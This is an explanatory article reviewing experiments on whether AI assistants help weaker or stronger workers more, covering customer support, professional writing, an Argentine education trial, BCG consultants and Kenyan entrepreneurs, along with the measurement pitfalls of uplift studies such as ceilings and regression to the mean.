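# Does AI assistance help novices or experts more? Evidence from work, medicine and dangerous uses

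## What does it mean for AI to help one group more than another?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions, draft text and write computer code. Since 2022, economists, psychologists and medical researchers have run experiments to measure how much these assistants improve people's work. Many also compare newcomers with veterans, weak performers with strong ones, or people with and without degrees. Compression means that AI narrows the performance gap between weaker and stronger users, and amplification means that AI widens it.

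Well-run experiments have found that AI can either narrow or widen the gap. Benzell and Myers (2025), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, listed ten recent studies that measured it. The gap narrowed in seven, which covered advertising copy, legal work, coding, consulting, professional writing, customer support and taxi driving, and widened in three, on investment analysis, entrepreneurship and debating. Five of the seven and all of the three were randomised trials, the strongest design available, so poor methods probably don't explain the split. Some results don't fit either pattern neatly. *AI and jobs*, a literature review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), describes an experiment in which Haslberger and colleagues gave three written tasks to 1,041 working-age adults in the UK. ChatGPT made people faster and better at all three, but it did not narrow the gaps between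 occupational groups, and performance became slightly more unequal on the most ambiguous task.

Some of this disagreement is real, because the tasks and the AI systems differ. But some of it arises because researchers mean several different things by "skill" and by "more".

### What a trial compares

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign participants to work with the AI or without it (the control group). Because the two groups differ only by chance at the start, researchers can attribute a later difference between them to the AI, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain.

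Without random assignment, a study can get the answer wrong, because motivated people ask for feedback and also improve for other reasons. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) covers people who chose when to ask an AI for feedback. Highly skilled people seemed to get more out of each piece of feedback than less skilled people did, but after the analysis accounted for who sought feedback and when, the feedback had no average effect on performance.

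A lottery can decide who gets access to the AI, but people still choose how much to use it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba in which usage was 39.3% among the customer-service agents with the lowest earlier ratings and 18.3% among those with the highest. If the weaker agents gain more from access in a case like this, the tool may be more useful to them, or they may just use it more often.

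Uplift is how much better a person does with AI than a similar person does with other available tools, such as the internet. A chatbot that only repeats what anyone could find with a search engine gives no uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) measures uplift on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics against what people can do with internet access. Keeping AI out of that baseline is getting harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests in chemistry and biology, warns that search engines now contain AI, and that people in a control group may use a chatbot at home after hours. In either case, the control group gets some of the AI's help, so the measured uplift is too small.

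The word "uplift" also presupposes improvement, but AI sometimes makes people perform worse, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label. In a trial with Korean undergraduates that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues review, ChatGPT lowered scores on a mathematics task, most of all among the weakest students, who could not spot its mistakes. Uplift can therefore be zero or negative, and it can be negative for one group while it is positive for another.

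### What counts as skill

Some studies group people by time in the job, but Benzell and Myers note that the usual practice is to split workers into high and low performers based on their output before the experiment. The two groupings overlap only partly, since some veterans are mediocre and some recruits are excellent within weeks.

Having more education is different from being an expert at a task. For *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45, and divided them by whether they had completed more than half of a degree or other course after secondary school. They recruited outside firms because employers select their staff, so colleagues in the same job tend to have similar schooling. Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss, studied several sources of information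 about a business problem, and wrote a reply with a diagnosis and a solution. The task needed no specialist knowledge, so the more educated participants were not experts in it. The results therefore concern general education and do not show what AI does for someone with ten years of experience in a job.

Knowledge of the particular task is narrower than any of these. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, analyzed coding sessions in *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). The paper counts a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust as a beginner at Rust. It counts an accountant who has never used the language Python as an expert at the task of creating a bookkeeping script if they know exactly which rules the script must enforce and catch the case it gets wrong.

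People also differ in how practiced they are with AI itself. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had 179 students at Texas A&M University spend three days teaching themselves about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Some could use only ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except such models. Competence at questioning the AI and at filtering and checking its answers predicted who gained from it, while grades and prior knowledge did not. This evidence is only suggestive, because the students rated their own competence and because they were using a chatbot to study chatbots, which makes it hard to separate knowing the tool from knowing the subject.

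A surgeon with twenty years of practice who has never used a chatbot is an expert in surgery but a beginner with AI, and a first-year student who uses one all day is the opposite. A trial that grouped people by medical knowledge would class the surgeon as the expert, while one that grouped them by experience with AI would class the student as the expert. The two trials could report opposite results even if both people behaved identically in each.

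For most purposes, it is most useful to define novices and experts by their training and experience in the task at hand. A novice has little or none, whatever their general ability, and an expert has deep training or long experience. A physics professor is therefore a novice at drafting contracts. Studies that group people by education or earlier scores provide only indirect evidence about novices and experts, and applying a result from novices to experts requires separate evidence.

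### Bigger by which measure?

Even once the groups are defined, "gains more" can mean different things. In an invented example, novices succeed at a task 10% of the time without AI and 30% with it, while experts succeed 60% of the time without AI and 80% with it.

| Measure | Novices | Experts | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, without and with AI | 10% to 30% | 60% to 80% | |
| Gain in percentage points | 20 | 20 | Equal |
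| Success rate multiplied by | 3 | 1.33 | Novices |
| Odds of success multiplied by | 3.9 | 2.7 | Novices |
| Share of failures removed | 22% | 50% | Experts |

Odds are successes divided by failures. The novices start with one success for every nine failures and end with three for every seven, so their odds rise from 0.11 to 0.43, a factor of 3.9. The experts start with six successes for every four failures and end with eight for every two, so their odds rise from 1.5 to 4, a factor of 2.7. The novices' failure rate falls from 90% to 70%, which removes about 22% of their failures, while the experts' falls from 40% to 20%, which removes half of theirs.

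The same numbers can therefore be reported as compression if we compare success rates, or as amplification if we compare failure rates. Experts succeeded six times as often as novices before AI and only 2.7 times as often with it. But novices failed 2.25 times as often as experts before AI and 3.5 times as often with it. The gap in percentage points stayed at 50.

Each of these measures has a legitimate use. An employer with equal numbers of both groups who wants more finished work should look at percentage points, because they give the number of extra successes. A hospital may care more about failures, since each one is a patient with the wrong diagnosis. According to Benzell and Myers, experiments on work most often use the plain difference in output between people who started high and people who started low, while other common measures of inequality divide by the overall level. Two studies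 may therefore disagree about who gained more only because they used different measures.

### Ceilings and lucky scores

Someone who already scores 95 out of 100 can gain at most five points. This ceiling effect can make scores show compression even when the AI helps the strong as much as the weak, because the test can't measure the strong group's full gain.

Riedl and Weidmann's *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) analysed answers from 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The participants worked first alone and then with one of two AI models. Those with the lowest ability gained most, which Riedl and Weidmann attribute partly to the most able having less room to improve. They also report that the variance in ability, which is based on squared distances from the average, shrank by 59% with AI. The standard deviation, which is closer to the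 ordinary idea of spread, shrank by about 35%.

Researchers can check for ceilings or try to prevent them. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies a programming course, excludes six students with competition-level skill who had already mastered the material. Among the rest, students who already knew some Python still gained about a quarter of a standard deviation less than beginners. The evidence for that difference is weak (p = 0.066), and a ceiling could still have limited the gains of others who started fairly near the top. Cruces and colleagues checked the scores of participants who had AI and found them well spread out, so a general clustering at full marks does not explain their result.

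Tests also have floors. If a task is so hard that novices fail it with or without AI, their measured gain is zero, even if the AI helped them complete most of it.

Sorting people by an earlier score can mislead in a subtler way, because any score reflects both ability and luck. Some people at the bottom of a first test had a bad day, and most of them will do better on a second test without help. Some at the top guessed well and will tend to score lower the second time. This effect, called regression to the mean, looks exactly like compression.

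*Regression to the Mean in Pre–Post Testing* (Furrow, 2019) calculates the size of this effect. In a simple model with no real change, each extra point on the first test lowers the expected change by one minus the correlation between the two tests. With a correlation of 0.6, a student who starts two points below the average is expected to score 0.8 points higher on the second test without any real improvement. Furrow simulated 10,000 classes under these conditions and divided each into quarters by first score. By chance alone, scores rose sharply in the bottom quarter and fell sharply in the top quarter.

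To separate the effect of AI from luck, a study can give each group its own control group, comparing low scorers with AI to low scorers without it, and high scorers with AI to high scorers without it. Luck then fades equally on both sides of each comparison, and the remaining difference is the effect of the AI. Sorting people by a separate measure, such as school grades, also works. Neither method helps if the groups are too small. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of a trial large enough to detect a moderate overall effect but with only a 10% chance of detecting a plausible difference between novices and experts. If such a trial finds no difference between the groups, that is very little evidence that AI helps them equally.

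### Improving most and performing best

Even if a trial avoided all of these problems and novices really did gain more, they may still perform much worse with AI than experts do with AI, because the size of a gain doesn't determine the final level of performance.

The Argentine trial shows both. Scores here are in standard deviations above the average for less educated people without AI. More educated people without AI scored 0.548. AI added 1.242 for the less educated and 0.834 for the more educated, bringing them to 1.242 and about 1.38. The gap fell by three quarters, to 0.139, with the more educated still ahead. But less educated people with AI scored far above more educated people without it. Whether AI "replaces" schooling depends on which of these comparisons is meant.

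Riedl and Weidmann also found that people who scored lower alone gained more from AI, while those who scored higher alone still had higher final scores with it. But the ranking partly changed. The correlation between people's ability alone and their ability with AI was only 0.34, where 1 would mean an unchanged order. It was 0.64 in a subsample that had answered more questions alone, which suggests that some of the change in ranking came from measuring ability with too few questions. People who did best alone were still likely, though not certain, to do best with AI.

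The pattern may also change with the next AI model. Benzell and Myers treat a job as a bundle of tasks, in which a worker hands a task to the AI whenever the AI does it better. In a small example with invented numbers, a job has two tasks, and output is the square root of the two skill levels multiplied together. The novice has skill 4 at both tasks and produces 4, while the expert has skill 9 at both and produces 9, so the gap is 5. If an AI can do the first task at level 9, the novice hands it over and produces 6, the expert gains nothing, and the gap falls to 3. If a later AI can do the first task at level 36, both workers hand it over. The novice then produces 12 and the expert 18, and the gap of 6 is wider than it was without AI, because much better work on the first task multiplies the expert's advantage at the second. The gap can widen even with the first AI if the stronger worker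 is weak at the task it takes over. The model assumes that people know when the AI is better than they are, which the Korean mathematics students clearly did not.

For dangerous uses, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems, the gain and the final level raise concerns about different people. Large gains for novices could let many people attempt a harmful act they could not have attempted before, while a high final level for experts could make a few already capable people more likely to succeed. Which adds more to the danger also depends on how many novices and experts there are and how many of each would try.

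## Why did less skilled workers gain most in customer support and writing?

The best-known case of compression comes from a large company that sells business software to small firms in the United States. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 of its customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, while the company introduced an AI assistant. The agents answered technical questions by text chat. A typical chat lasted about 40 minutes, and the agent spent most of it working out what had gone wrong. The assistant, which ran on OpenAI's early language model GPT-3, suggested replies during the chat and linked to the company's technical documents. Only the agent saw the suggestions and could send, edit or ignore them.

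Agents in the same team got the assistant in different months because each first needed a three-hour training session, only two trainers ran the sessions, and the budget capped the number of users. The rollout happened mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, with the average share of a team with access rising from 5% in October 2020 to 70% in January 2021. Access was not randomly assigned, but the staggered rollout let the researchers compare how agents' work changed after they got the assistant with how the work of agents without it changed over the same months.

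The study's weak point is that managers chose which agents got the assistant first. Agents who eventually got it had been resolving 2.0 problems an hour beforehand, compared with 1.7 for those who never did. Comparing agents with their own earlier records removes steady differences like this one, but it would not help if managers had picked people who were about to improve anyway. To check for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reran the analysis using the date when an agent's team first got access, which should depend much less on that agent's prospects, and the estimated gain was larger.

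In the main analysis, agents with the assistant resolved 0.30 more problems an hour, a rise of about 15%. Nearly all of the gain came from speed, as chats became 3.7 minutes shorter and agents handled more of them at once. The share of problems resolved stayed close to 82%, and customer satisfaction barely changed.

The average hides a steep slope. Among the fifth of agents with the lowest skill, measured by speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction before they had the AI, output rose by 36%. In the top fifth it did not change significantly. Agents in their first month gained about 0.7 resolved problems an hour, and agents with more than a year in the job gained nothing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the overall gain for less skilled and less experienced agents at about 30%. (The figures of 14% and 34%, which people still quote, come from Brynjolfsson and colleagues' 2023 draft.)

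Some of the 36% gain could be luck, through regression to the mean. But the researchers found that output rose in the top, middle and bottom thirds. Luck alone would have pulled the top third down, so it can't explain the whole gain. The result for newcomers, which bears most directly on novices, is less open to this doubt because agents were grouped by months in the job, not by a score that chance could have lowered. New agents without the AI took eight to ten months to go from 1.8 resolved problems an hour to about 2.5. Those who had it from the start took two months.

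### How the best agents' habits could reach newcomers

The proposed explanation is that the assistant learned from past chats how good agents work. The company's records showed how quickly each chat ended and whether it solved the problem. The assistant's developer trained the model on these chats and gave extra weight to those handled by top performers. Much of this skill is hard to write down in a manual, such as knowing when to ask another question before offering a fix, or how to calm an angry customer. But a language model can learn from the chats which wording and order of questions tend to come before a good result.

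During a live chat, the assistant suggests those moves to every agent. This gives newcomers questions they would not have thought to ask, but adds little for top agents, who were about to type roughly the same thing. On this account, the benefit shrinks as skill rises and disappears around the level of the agents whose chats were given extra weight.

Several of the paper's results bear on this account, some more strongly than others. Agents who followed the suggestions more closely gained more. The gain was close to 25% for the fifth who followed them most in their first month and 10% for the fifth who followed them least. This is weak evidence, because people who are willing to take suggestions may also differ in other ways.

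If weaker agents were picking up the habits of stronger ones, their language should also have become more similar. Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored how similar texts were in meaning, from 0 to 1. Chats by low-skilled and high-skilled agents had a similarity of 0.55 without AI and 0.61 with it. The rise is larger than it looks, because even a high-skilled agent's own chats from before and after the AI arrived had a similarity of only 0.67. The weaker agents' writing also changed more than the stronger agents' did, which fits the idea that the weaker agents were mostly the ones adapting. But any shared source of phrases will make people's writing more alike, even if the phrases didn't come from the best agents, and the researchers call this analysis only suggestive.

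Software failures provided a better test of whether agents had learned anything. The assistant occasionally stopped working for some agents, for a few minutes to a few hours. During these outages, agents who had been using it still finished chats about 15% to 25% faster than they had before they got it. The exact size is uncertain because outages were rare and the chats during them may have been unusual, but the pattern over time is more informative. Agents who lost the assistant after one month were hardly faster than before, while those who lost it after three months were clearly faster. Only agents who had followed the suggestions closely improved. Those who had mostly ignored them got no faster despite just as many extra months of practice, so ordinary experience does not explain the result, and some agents seem to have learned from the assistant.

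The gains also varied with how common a problem was. Chats became about 10% shorter for the most common problems, 14% shorter for moderately rare ones and 11% shorter for the rarest. Even new agents can handle a common problem such as a password reset without help, and the model had few past chats to learn from on very rare problems. On moderately rare problems, the model had seen enough cases to help agents who had not. Among topics that were equally common overall, agents saved 15% of their time on the problems they had met least and 10% on those they had met most. So the benefit depended on how much better the assistant was than the individual agent at a given problem, which is a more general explanation than that the assistant passes on top performers' habits.

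The best agents' practices probably don't explain all of the weaker agents' gains. The assistant also made agents' English more fluent, and it did so more in the Philippines than in the United States. GPT-3 could write idiomatic American English before it was trained on any support chats, so some of the weaker agents' gains may have come from the underlying model rather than from their best colleagues.

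### Why the best agents did slightly worse

Top agents handled slightly more chats an hour with the AI, but they resolved a slightly smaller share of problems and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the AI's suggestions may have distracted these agents, or led them to send an adequate reply when they could have written a better one. Top agents increased their use of the suggestions as quickly as everyone else. That may make future versions of the assistant worse, because these agents' chats are used to train them.

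The Alibaba experiment, which did assign access to the AI by lottery, found a similar pattern. *Generative AI in Action* follows 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job over four weeks in early 2024. They handled short chats about refunds and deliveries, often several at once. Access to the AI raised customer ratings by 0.81 points on a five-point scale for the fifth of agents with the lowest earlier ratings, and lowered them by 0.28 points for the top fifth. On average, it made no difference to how many customers came back with the same problem within three days. The assistant could improve the conversation, but Alibaba's rules still limited what agents could offer.

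The estimated effects of AI on ratings may be somewhat too large. Among the lowest-rated agents with AI, average ratings rose from 2.18 to 2.98, which is almost exactly the estimated effect of the AI. But some of that rise should have happened by chance, because agents were grouped using only about 33 ratings each. This problem is less likely to affect the results on other measures. The lowest-rated agents also finished chats 5.7% faster, and slightly more of the top agents' customers contacted support again within three days.

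Top agents may have done worse with the AI because they divided their attention between chats. In the chat records, they spent more time in other customers' chats before returning to the one they had left when they used the AI, and they replied more slowly. More of their customers also made contact again within ten minutes. The evidence on time away is fairly weak (p < 0.1), but the study found little support for two other explanations. The AI's diagnoses were no less accurate for top agents, and top agents relied on it less than others did. Nobody in this trial had a full year of experience, so the "top performers" were talented newcomers, not experts.

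### When the AI does the writing

The gap between weaker and stronger workers can also narrow without anyone passing on a skill. *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, by Noy and Zhang, reports an experiment run in January and February 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. In it, 453 college-educated professionals were given two short writing tasks from their own occupations, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the results without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

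ChatGPT cut the time for the second task by 40% and raised quality by 18%. It also weakened the correlation between a person's first and second grades, which was 0.41 in the control group and 0.14 in the ChatGPT group. Luck can't explain the drop, because it would have affected the control group too. People with low first grades wrote better and faster with ChatGPT, while people with high first grades kept their level and saved about ten minutes.

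In the writing trial, ChatGPT mostly did the work for people rather than teaching them to write, and it had not learned from the trial's best writers. In a working paper from March 2023, Noy and Zhang reasoned that if human skill and ChatGPT were adding to each other, people would spend real time improving the AI's draft, and their finished texts would be better than ChatGPT's raw output. They saw neither. People who edited were active for about three minutes after pasting in the text, and longer editing did not bring better grades. Graders gave the participants' finished texts no higher marks than unedited text from ChatGPT. The two versions of the paper differ on how many people submitted the AI's text untouched (68% in the working paper, 33% in the later one), but in both, editing made no measurable difference.

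When people submit the AI's text, the gap between weaker and stronger writers closes because the grade no longer depends much on who submitted it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the text earns a 5 from the graders. Someone who would have earned a 3 alone gains two points, while someone who would have earned a 5 only saves time. In the working paper, people who were poor writers compared with their other abilities gained no more than people whose writing was their strength. We would expect this if ChatGPT were replacing the whole effort and not just repairing weak prose.

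The two explanations imply different outcomes once the AI is gone. A support agent who has absorbed a better way of diagnosing problems should keep some of the benefit, and the outages suggest that some agents did. There is no obvious reason to expect that a person who pasted in a press release from ChatGPT would write the next one better. Noy and Zhang did not retest their participants without ChatGPT, but the experiment in Argentina included such a test.

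### Unequal schooling and a business problem

In an experiment that Cruces and colleagues ran between September and November 2025, AI closed about three quarters of the performance gap between more and less educated adults. The AI was GPT-4.1, a much stronger model than those behind the support assistant and the early ChatGPT. Participants worked from a report on a struggling cafeteria, food delivery service or home appliances store, and could earn up to about 18 US dollars for good work. The AI already had the report, so participants didn't need to know how to supply it.

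Two thirds of the score came from the content of the answer and one third from the writing. An AI model graded the answers, and its scores correlated above 0.9 with those of two economics students who graded a tenth of the answers by hand. The gap between less and more educated participants narrowed on both content and writing, so the AI did more than polish prose. Without AI, 50% of the less educated and 65% of the more educated participants identified the root cause of the problem. With AI, those figures rose to 84% and 88%. About 13% of the control group seem to have used an AI against the rules, so the true gains may be somewhat larger than measured.

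The researchers then read the chat logs of the 471 people who used the assistant, with an AI model sorting the conversations. Both groups used it about equally, sending nearly three messages on average and asking for help with about 61% of the parts of the task. About two thirds of users told the AI to draft the reply. This largely explains the compression, because a person with little schooling could get most of a good answer just by asking for one.

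More educated users gave the AI more detailed guidance on how to reason about the problem and were about 7 percentage points more likely to open with a highly specific request. They also more often combined the AI's text with their own writing, while less educated users were 10 percentage points more likely to paste it into their answer whole. Cruces and colleagues think these habits help explain why a gap of 0.139 standard deviations remained between the two groups. That is plausible, but the evidence from the logs is only correlational, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant.

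### What was left without the AI

Right after the task, all participants answered questions about it without AI. They explained the root cause in their own words, as if their boss had asked, and answered two multiple-choice questions. The more educated participants scored 0.300 standard deviations higher than the less educated in the control group, and 0.200 higher among those who had access to AI during the task.

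The AI closed three quarters of the gap between more and less educated participants while it was available. A few minutes later, without the AI, at most a third of the gap was still closed, and even that could be due to chance (p = 0.398). Earlier access to the AI did no harm on average. Less educated participants who had used it scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who had not, a small but real gain. The gain among more educated participants was smaller and not statistically significant.

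What people retained depended on how they had worked. Cruces and colleagues grouped participants with AI access by whether they had asked the AI for help with many or few parts of the task and whether they had spent more or less than the median time on the task. The scores below are in standard deviations above the average for less educated participants without AI.

| How participants worked | Score on the task | Score afterwards, without AI |
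|---|---|---|
| Much AI help, more time | 1.88 | 0.73 |
| Much AI help, less time | 1.97 | 0.07 |
| Little AI help, more time | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Little AI help, less time | 0.55 | -0.15 |

People who got a lot of help from the AI and finished quickly handed in work as good as anyone's, but minutes later they explained the problem barely better than the average less educated person who had never had the AI. Those who got as much help but took longer explained it far better. People were not randomly assigned to take longer, however, and conscientious people may both work more slowly and remember more. The differences remained after the researchers accounted for education, age, gender and work experience, which makes conscientiousness a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. The questions were also about the same business problem, so they tested whether people had understood it but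 not whether they could solve a new one.

### Common tasks with good answers

Customer support, press releases and the Argentine business problem share some features that favour weaker workers. All are common kinds of work with plenty of examples to learn from. At the support company, 16 topics made up more than 90% of all chats, and the products changed slowly. Noy and Zhang point out that their tasks needed clear, fairly generic writing but not precise facts or knowledge of a particular company, and that a short prompt could describe each one completely. The Argentine task came with all the information needed to solve it.

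The AI's answers were also usually good in all of these studies. A person who accepted them without much thought would mostly do well, so there was little need for discernment, the ability to tell a right AI answer from a wrong one. Discernment is one of the main things experts have and novices lack. The support assistant also gave no suggestions on topics for which it had too little training data, which spared agents some of its likely mistakes. Trusting AI this readily can lead to worse results elsewhere. Management consultants, for example, did worse with AI on a task beyond its abilities.

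These studies also provide less evidence about experts than the word "compression" might suggest. The Argentine participants were not experts in the task. Noy and Zhang's participants were all experienced professionals, so their study compares stronger and weaker performers but includes no novices. Only the support company study included both complete newcomers and people with more than a year in the same job.

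### Would current models give the same result?

The percentages were measured with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, and current models are far more capable. The principle that people gain where the AI is better than they are at the task should hold for longer, and it will apply to more tasks as models improve. For example, Noy and Zhang's participants could not rely on ChatGPT for facts, but newer models are more accurate and can look things up. On short, self-contained tasks like those in these experiments, AI will probably still narrow the gap between less and more skilled workers, perhaps by even more.

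The finding that the best workers gain little is much less certain. An assistant that imitates a company's top agents has little to offer those agents. But a current model draws on far more than one company's chats, so even the best agents may learn something new from it.

Whether the gap then narrows or widens depends on how much of the job the AI can do. In the model by Benzell and Myers, the gap disappears if the AI surpasses everyone at every task in the job, and the most direct way to close it is for the AI to improve at all the tasks together. Otherwise the gap may narrow and then widen, as it does in the earlier example with two tasks and in many of the cases Benzell and Myers study. Cruces and colleagues warn that their result comes from one generation of AI and could weaken or reverse.

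The experiments are also limited because they compare people doing the same fixed set of tasks, as Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*. We therefore can't learn from them whether a capable AI leads novices to attempt tasks they would otherwise never have tried. They mostly measure how AI helps workers, and provide less evidence about AI replacing them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the support company could have handled the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours of work, but we can't tell from a narrower gap between agents which of them would have kept their jobs.

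## What happens when the AI's advice may be wrong?

Two experiments from 2023 tested cases where it was risky to accept the AI's answers without much thought, unlike in customer support and writing. Both used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. One studied elite management consultants, and the other studied small-business owners in Kenya.

### Consultants on an easy and a hard task for AI

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023; revised version in *Organization Science*, 2026), report an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm that accepts only about 1% of applicants. Each consultant first did a baseline task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it well. Good work could raise the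 consultants' bonuses.

About half of the consultants (385) had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch, which involved 18 smaller tasks, such as dividing the market into groups of customers and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do this kind of work well from simple instructions. According to the published version, consultants with GPT-4 completed about 12% more tasks than the control group and worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their answers about 32% higher.

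Weaker consultants seemed to gain the most. In the 2023 version of the paper, consultants who had scored below average on the baseline task improved by 43%, and those above average by 17%. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a summary of the published version from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, gives lower figures of 31% for the bottom half and 11% for the top half.

Both pairs of figures compare consultants with their own earlier scores on a task about a new drink, not with similar consultants who had no AI, so some of the difference between weaker and stronger consultants is probably regression to the mean. The baseline score was also a poor guide to later performance, since each extra point on it went with only about 0.17 extra points on the shoe task. AI may have weakened that link, because two thirds of the consultants were using it, but luck could still have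 affected the scores a lot. The overall gain of 32% doesn't have this problem because it comes from a comparison with the control group.

Everyone in the experiment had passed BCG's hiring process, so even the weaker consultants weren't novices. Most participants were early in their careers. We can therefore use the results to compare better and worse junior professionals, but we can learn little from them about complete beginners or people with decades of experience.

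The other 373 consultants got a task that the researchers had designed so that the AI would fail. They had to advise the chief executive of an imaginary clothing company on which of its three brands to invest in. The correct answer depended on details in notes from interviews with company insiders, although a spreadsheet seemed to contain all the necessary data. GPT-4 tended to miss the interview details and recommend the wrong brand.

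Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% with GPT-4 and 60% with both GPT-4 and the training materials. Surprisingly, the materials seemed to lower accuracy here, though they had slightly improved people's work on the shoe task. The evidence for this drop is fairly weak (p = 0.08). Perhaps the training led people to rely on GPT-4 more without making them better at noticing its mistakes.

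The mistakes were also hard for other people to notice. Graders who didn't know the right answer scored the recommendations for coherence and persuasiveness. They gave an average of 5.9 out of 10 to consultants without AI, 6.9 to those with GPT-4 and 7.3 to those with GPT-4 and the training. AI raised these scores even among consultants who had picked the wrong brand.

The researchers chose this single task because the AI would fail at it. Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the study, wrote on his blog, One Useful Thing, that finding such a task "wasn't easy". The fall of 19 percentage points therefore doesn't measure how often AI misleads professionals. The main results also don't separate weaker from stronger consultants on this task, so we can't tell which of them the AI harmed more.

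### The jagged frontier

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between what AI does well and what it does badly a "jagged technological frontier", because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. Planning a product launch and choosing a brand to invest in are both ordinary work for a consultant, but GPT-4 was good at planning the launch and bad at choosing the brand.

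This makes it hard to judge an AI the way we judge colleagues. If a colleague plans an excellent product launch, we can reasonably expect them to read the interview notes properly too. We would have been wrong to expect that of GPT-4, and nothing in its confident, well-written answer would have shown us the mistake.

The frontier also moves as models improve. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4 and may well solve the brand case, but better models can still be uneven. Dell'Acqua and colleagues quote a 2025 post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who links the unevenness to how companies train models. Training can reward correct answers where a computer can check them automatically, so abilities "spike" near those areas, which don't include business strategy.

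### Business advice in Kenya

The brand case had one right answer. An AI can suggest dozens of sensible-sounding changes to someone running a small shop, but only some of them will suit that shop. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested AI advice on 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs recruited through Facebook. Their businesses included poultry farms, fast-food outlets and internet cafés. The typical owner was 26 and had been in business for a year, and about half had finished college.

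The researchers randomly chose 322 of the owners to receive a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp, which answered each question with three to five suggestions. The other 318 received business guides, which hardly any of them seem to have used. Over the next two months, the researchers surveyed both groups up to four times about revenue and profit.

On average, the assistant had no detectable effect, but its effect differed between weak and strong businesses. In the published version of the study, businesses that had been performing below the median did nearly 10% worse because of the AI, while those above it may have done over 15% better. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance and compared each half with its own control group, so regression to the mean can't explain the result. The evidence is stronger for the harm than for the benefit. After correcting for testing several results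 at once, Otis and colleagues report a p-value of 0.02 for the loss among weak businesses and 0.09 for the gain among strong ones.

### Why did weak businesses do worse?

Otis and colleagues' later analysis did not support the explanation that the owners of weak businesses asked worse questions. An early summary of the study for the SIE Workshop had given roughly that explanation, saying that these owners had sought help with much harder problems. In the later analysis, weak and strong performers sent similar numbers of messages about similar topics, and received similar advice. The researchers also trained a computer model to guess from an owner's questions whether the business was weak or strong. It was right 49% of the time, which is no better than chance, and it did no better with the AI's answers.

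The two groups did differ in what they changed afterwards. Among weak businesses, 41% of owners without the AI mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes, and the AI raised that share by about 12 percentage points. Among strong businesses, the AI had no clear effect on that share, but owners with the AI described more specific changes, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café or finding another source of power during blackouts. They also used about 20% more unusual words than similar owners without the AI, which the researchers treat as a sign that the changes were tailored to the business.

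Otis and colleagues conclude that the strong performers were better at picking out the good advice from a mix of good and bad. Their article for managers, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), says more bluntly that weaker performers lacked the judgement to filter out generic or misleading advice. Following bad advice can hurt a business, since a discount that brings in few extra customers lowers revenue and an unsuccessful advert costs money.

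That explanation is plausible, but the trial doesn't establish it. The analysis of what owners changed was exploratory, and the explanation had already changed once. Discounts and adverts can't be bad in general, because strong performers without the AI mentioned them more often than weak ones did (55% against 41%). They must have been a bad fit for these particular businesses, which the study doesn't observe directly. An owner with excellent judgement can also have a weak business because of its location or a lack of cash. Owners with spare cash can add a new product, while a price cut needs no money up front. Some advertising may also pay off only after the two months the surveys covered.

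The researchers had warned owners who had the assistant that its advice might be wrong or unhelpful, and had encouraged them to think carefully about which suggestions to follow, but this did not prevent the harm.

### Discernment without expertise

People who know a subject are usually better at questioning and checking an AI's answers about it. But the experiment by Anand and Idan suggests that people can have this skill without knowing much about the subject. The skill mattered more than prior knowledge in the experiment, and students who started with little knowledge gained more from ChatGPT than others did, but only if they had the skill.

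Prior knowledge may still matter. A trial with 179 students could easily miss a moderate effect, and 29 people dropped out, 20 of them from the group without ChatGPT. Students who knew very little at the start also did not clearly benefit more from ChatGPT than from ordinary study materials. Anand and Idan suspect that these students didn't know what to ask, or couldn't tell when an explanation was incomplete. It is also unclear whether the students rated their own AI skill, because the paper describes that skill in one place as inferred from their behaviour.

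If people lack discernment, someone else may be able to supply some of it. Some of the less knowledgeable students with ChatGPT also got a sensibly ordered list of topics to study. They averaged 45% on the final exam, compared with 38% for similar students with ChatGPT alone, and their scores varied less. The list seemed to help students with the least AI skill most, though the evidence for these differences is weak (p < 0.10). Studying for an extra hour a day made no difference.

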